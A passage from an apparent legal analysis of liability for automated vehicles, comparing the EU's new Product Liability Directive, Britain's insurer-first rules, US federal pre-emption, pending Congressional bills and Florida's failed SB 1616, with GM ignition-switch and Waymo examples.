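The directive covers death, injury, damage to other property and loss of personal data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or pure economic loss, so the GM owners who claimed for the lost value of their cars would have had to rely on a warranty or other national law. It does not provide for punitive damages.

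### Updates and missing updates

Manufacturers can normally escape liability under the directive by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. They cannot use that defence for software they still control, and they have control for as long as they can send updates. They are liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to send an update that a car needs to stay safe.

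Waymo introduced its school-bus fault in an August 2025 software release, long after many of the cars had entered service. Under the directive, Waymo could not defend an injury claim by showing that the cars were not defective when they entered service. If a car that had not yet received the November repair had hit a child, the claim could rest on the missing update. In American law, a claimant could get a similar result only through the narrower post-sale duty.

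Neither a repair nor a recall proves by itself that the earlier version was defective, but a court must take a recall into account. This is simpler than the American rules on later repairs. European courts may also treat a car as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If two cars run identical copies of driving software, this could spare the second victim most of the expense the first victim faced.

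### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each step easier. Anyone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a software log.

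Courts then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the defect is established and the harm is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court also presumes causation. In cases of great technical complexity, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

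The last presumption is the most contentious, and its effect depends on the country. Showing that a defect is "likely" is much the same task as an American plaintiff's, which is to show that a defect is more likely than not. But German judges normally need to be convinced almost to certainty, so the presumption makes a claimant's task much easier there. It would not have won every Toyota case. Ida St. John started from a standstill, and a judge who thought she had probably pressed the wrong pedal could not have found a defect likely.

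Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, from a law firm that advises companies, describes the presumptions as claimant-friendly. Manufacturers worry that they will have to pay for faults that did not exist because they could not prove that complicated software was free of them. The EU replies that injured people were losing because the evidence was technical and held by the company, and that equal protection for every technology will encourage people to adopt new ones. The risk to manufacturers seems greatest for those that kept poor records, since a company that can replay the drive and show what its software did should usually be able to rebut a presumption.

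The European Commission dropped a companion proposal on liability for carelessness involving AI in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were still split that October over bringing such rules back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### The development-risk defence

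Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not industry practice. That standard is at least as demanding as the expert standard in *Feldman*.

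For products that the maker still controls, the directive refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Courts will more likely hold the company to what science could have shown at any time while it could still update the car. If ignorance at the time of sale were enough, as a company might argue, a maker could learn of a fault a year after the sale, leave it in place and still be excused, which would undo the rule on missing updates.

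It is hard to say when a software fault is undiscoverable. The right test could in principle find any bug in a company's own code, even if it took a billion simulated miles, and the text sets no limit on cost. Read literally, the defence would almost never protect makers of driving software. It applies more naturally when the fault involves something new in the world, such as a trailer cover made of a material that no engineer had yet recorded.

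Each member state can drop the defence. A state that already did without it may carry on if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that drops it now may do so only for particular types of product, and only if the change is proportionate and in the public interest. It must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A government could therefore drop the defence for automated cars alone. The case for doing so is fairly good, because a fleet operator can insure against rare faults more easily than a pedestrian can.

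### Time limits

An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. All claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The ten years start again only if somebody substantially modifies the product, and an ordinary safety update would not count.

The ten-year limit on claims would have helped GM. The first Saturn Ions with the weak switch went on sale in 2002, so claims over them would have started to expire in 2012, more than a year before GM recalled any car. Victims who had not sued in time would have had to rely on national negligence law. The limit also fits badly with cars that makers control for their whole lives. Someone hurt by a faulty update to a twelve-year-old car would have to argue that the update was itself a new product. That argument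 is plausible because software now counts as a product.

### Which states have adopted it

By Reed Smith's count, only three of the 27 member states, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had finished transposing the directive by late summer 2026. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in early October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Sweden planned a vote for 25 November on a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)). Austria's government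 had not yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

Delay matters because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. If a state is late in writing a directive into national law, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. A victim who still loses may be able to sue the state.

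The national laws implementing the directive will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose wording that seems to let the presumptions apply when a claimant's difficulty in proving the case is less than "excessive", and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

### The ignition switch under the EU rules

If Brooke Melton had bought her 2005 Cobalt in Germany under these rules, her parents would have had to prove that the car was less safe than the public could expect and that this caused her death, but nothing about what GM knew. The low torque readings would not have raised a presumption of defect, because the 15 N-cm minimum was GM's own requirement and not a legal one. A stall on the road might have counted as an obvious malfunction if they could show that it happened. GM's conduct in the lawsuit would have helped them more, because its failure to disclose the 2006 change when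 the Georgia court ordered it to hand over its documents would be grounds for presuming a defect under the directive. GM could not have used the development-risk defence, since its supplier had measured the fault before any car went on sale. The internal documents would probably not have come out any sooner, because a European court can order disclosure only after somebody sues, and most have no equivalent of DeGiorgio's deposition. The family might also have seen messages to and from GM's in-house lawyers, which American rules tend to protect but which, according to Reed Smith, are not privileged in many member states.

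### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's rules for automated cars start from motor insurance. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people who are hurt. They do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The person in the driving seat can claim too, unless the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it should not have. Courts can reduce the payment if the victim was careless.

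The insurer then has two years to recover the money from anyone the victim could have sued, such as the manufacturer. It must rely on ordinary law, mainly negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old directive and includes a development-risk defence. If nobody could have discovered the fault, the insurer recovers nothing, and everyone who buys insurance pays. The British Act thus spreads the cost of unsuspected dangers, as the New Jersey Supreme Court wanted to do in *Beshada*, without making a manufacturer liable for something it could not have known.

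The scheme has weak points. It is unclear whether a robotaxi that has stopped properly at a red light "causes" an accident when a cyclist rides into it. Insurers may also refuse to pay an insured owner who did not install an update that the owner should have known was critical to safety, but must still pay other people. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for a missing update. This difference will matter less for cars that update themselves.

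The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a licensing system. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring, and the government must write its safety principles with the aim of making authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman and Widen propose a similar standard for American courts, but British regulators apply theirs before the car goes on sale. Each authorised car needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for driving offences while the car drives itself. They must still take over when the car signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. A licensed operator has similar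 duties for cars with no user-in-charge.

In June 2025 the government said that it would implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027 and bring forward small pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026. The insurer-first rule will protect few ordinary owners until carmakers have authorised cars to sell. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland, unlike Great Britain, must implement the new EU product liability directive by the same deadline as the member states. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

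### The ignition switch under the British rules

The Cobalt always needed a human driver, so the 2018 Act would not have covered it, and a British family would have had to prove a defect under the 1987 Act. If the same switch were in a car that was driving itself, and the key slipped on a motorway, victims would have to prove only that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer would also have to compensate them for the extra harm caused by the unopened airbags. The insurer, not the victims, would have a reason to ask for GM's emails, because it could recover its money only by proving a defect or negligence. An insurer that had paid for several crashes with unopened airbags would also be better able than one family to see a pattern and hire an engineer. But it could settle with GM in private, as the Meltons did in 2015, and the documents might then never become public.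 The 2024 Act gives the regulator power to demand safety information and makes it a crime for a company to mislead the regulator or withhold what it asks for. Those powers might have shortened the 20 months of delay that GM admitted, but they would have helped less in 2005, before GM had connected the switch with the airbags.

### Federal pre-emption in the United States

American law on automated cars is still mostly the states' ordinary tort law. Congress and federal regulators can displace it because federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. A federal statute bars states from setting their own car safety standards where a federal one exists, but its savings clause preserves injury claims against makers that complied with the federal standard.

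The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled that federal law pre-empted a lawsuit in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier was hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord, which had seat belts but no driver's airbag, hit a tree. Federal rules at the time let carmakers choose among airbags and other automatic restraints. The court held, by five votes to four, that regulators had wanted a mix of devices, partly to learn which worked and partly to win public acceptance. A verdict requiring an airbag in every car would have defeated that aim, so Geier could not sue over the lack of one.

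In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011) the court allowed a similar claim. Thanh Williamson died wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a Mazda minivan, and her family argued that the seat should have had a shoulder belt. The federal standard allowed either type, mainly because regulators thought shoulder belts in those seats would cost too much for the benefit. They were not trying to keep a variety of belts, so the claim did not obstruct any federal aim.

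These cases will matter more as the government regulates driving software, because the reasons an agency gives for a rule could decide many lawsuits. In July 2026 the Trump administration was preparing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Suppose a future standard lets makers of Level 2 cars check a driver's attention with either a camera or a steering-wheel sensor. If NHTSA explains that it allows the sensor to save money, an injured pedestrian could still argue that the car needed a camera. If NHTSA explains that it wants both kinds on the road to compare them, *Geier* could block her claim.

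### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers in federal court. Its test for design defects resembles the Restatement's, so a victim of an unforeseeable fault would still lose. States could keep stricter rules. Supporters want AI companies to face the same pressure as other manufacturers to make safe products, while critics in the technology industry say the threat of lawsuits would slow innovation. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it. The bill would change less for carmakers than for chatbot companies, because cars are already considered products.

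The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would change more by setting federal safety standards for automated vehicles, overriding state laws on them and allowing cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), which reported that unions resisted the bill. A House subcommittee sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, and wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), lists nothing later. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no, though she predicted an eventual bipartisan law (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* forecast a difficult path in the Senate, where the bill would need votes from both parties.

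Industry supporters want one national set of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* counted 34 states with their own laws on autonomous vehicles. It also cited the Chamber's own estimate that widespread use of the cars could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. That estimate supports the bill only if differing state laws are limiting the cars' use.

Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety on a draft of the bill, objected that companies could deploy cars commercially with no public notice and hardly any federal safety evaluation. He also said the bill would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and let companies hide the details. The reporting objection is serious for anyone trying to prove what a company knew. NHTSA learned of the gate collisions through Waymo's crash reports, and California's regulator stopped Cruise within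 weeks of the dragging. A bill that weakened both the reports and the state regulators would leave lawsuits as the main way to uncover a known defect, and victims could bring them only if Congress kept the savings clause.

A separate transportation bill, BUILD America 250, includes rules for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called this part significant bipartisan progress and noted that it borrows from the SELF DRIVE Act. In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transportation bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

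### Florida's Senate Bill 1616

Five months after the verdict against Tesla, a Florida senator proposed to shield the makers of driving systems from most such claims. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026) was meant to encourage innovation and give companies "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability". It died in the Senate's Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026.

The bill covered every system from Level 2 upwards. An injured person would have had to prove one of four things by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases: a known manufacturing defect in the system's hardware, a breach of a federal standard for driving systems, use outside the operational design domain, or fraud or intentional concealment of a known and dangerous defect. Punitive damages would have required proof of such fraud or concealment, and a company could have avoided them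 by showing that its design was state of the art.

The exception for the operational design domain did not apply to Level 2 cars, so the geofencing argument against Tesla would have failed. No exception covered a software defect that the company should have found, or one that it knew about and did not hide.

The strongest argument for the bill is that unpredictable verdicts may keep safer cars off the road. Its drafters could have addressed this by capping damages or by letting companies rely on a proven safety record, as Geistfeld suggests. Instead, they made almost every claim depend on what the company knew, without giving victims any new way to find that out. A company that logged few errors and investigated fewer would have been safer from lawsuits than one that looked for faults and recorded them. The bill also left "concealment" undefined, so a court would have had to decide whether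 silence about a fault counts.
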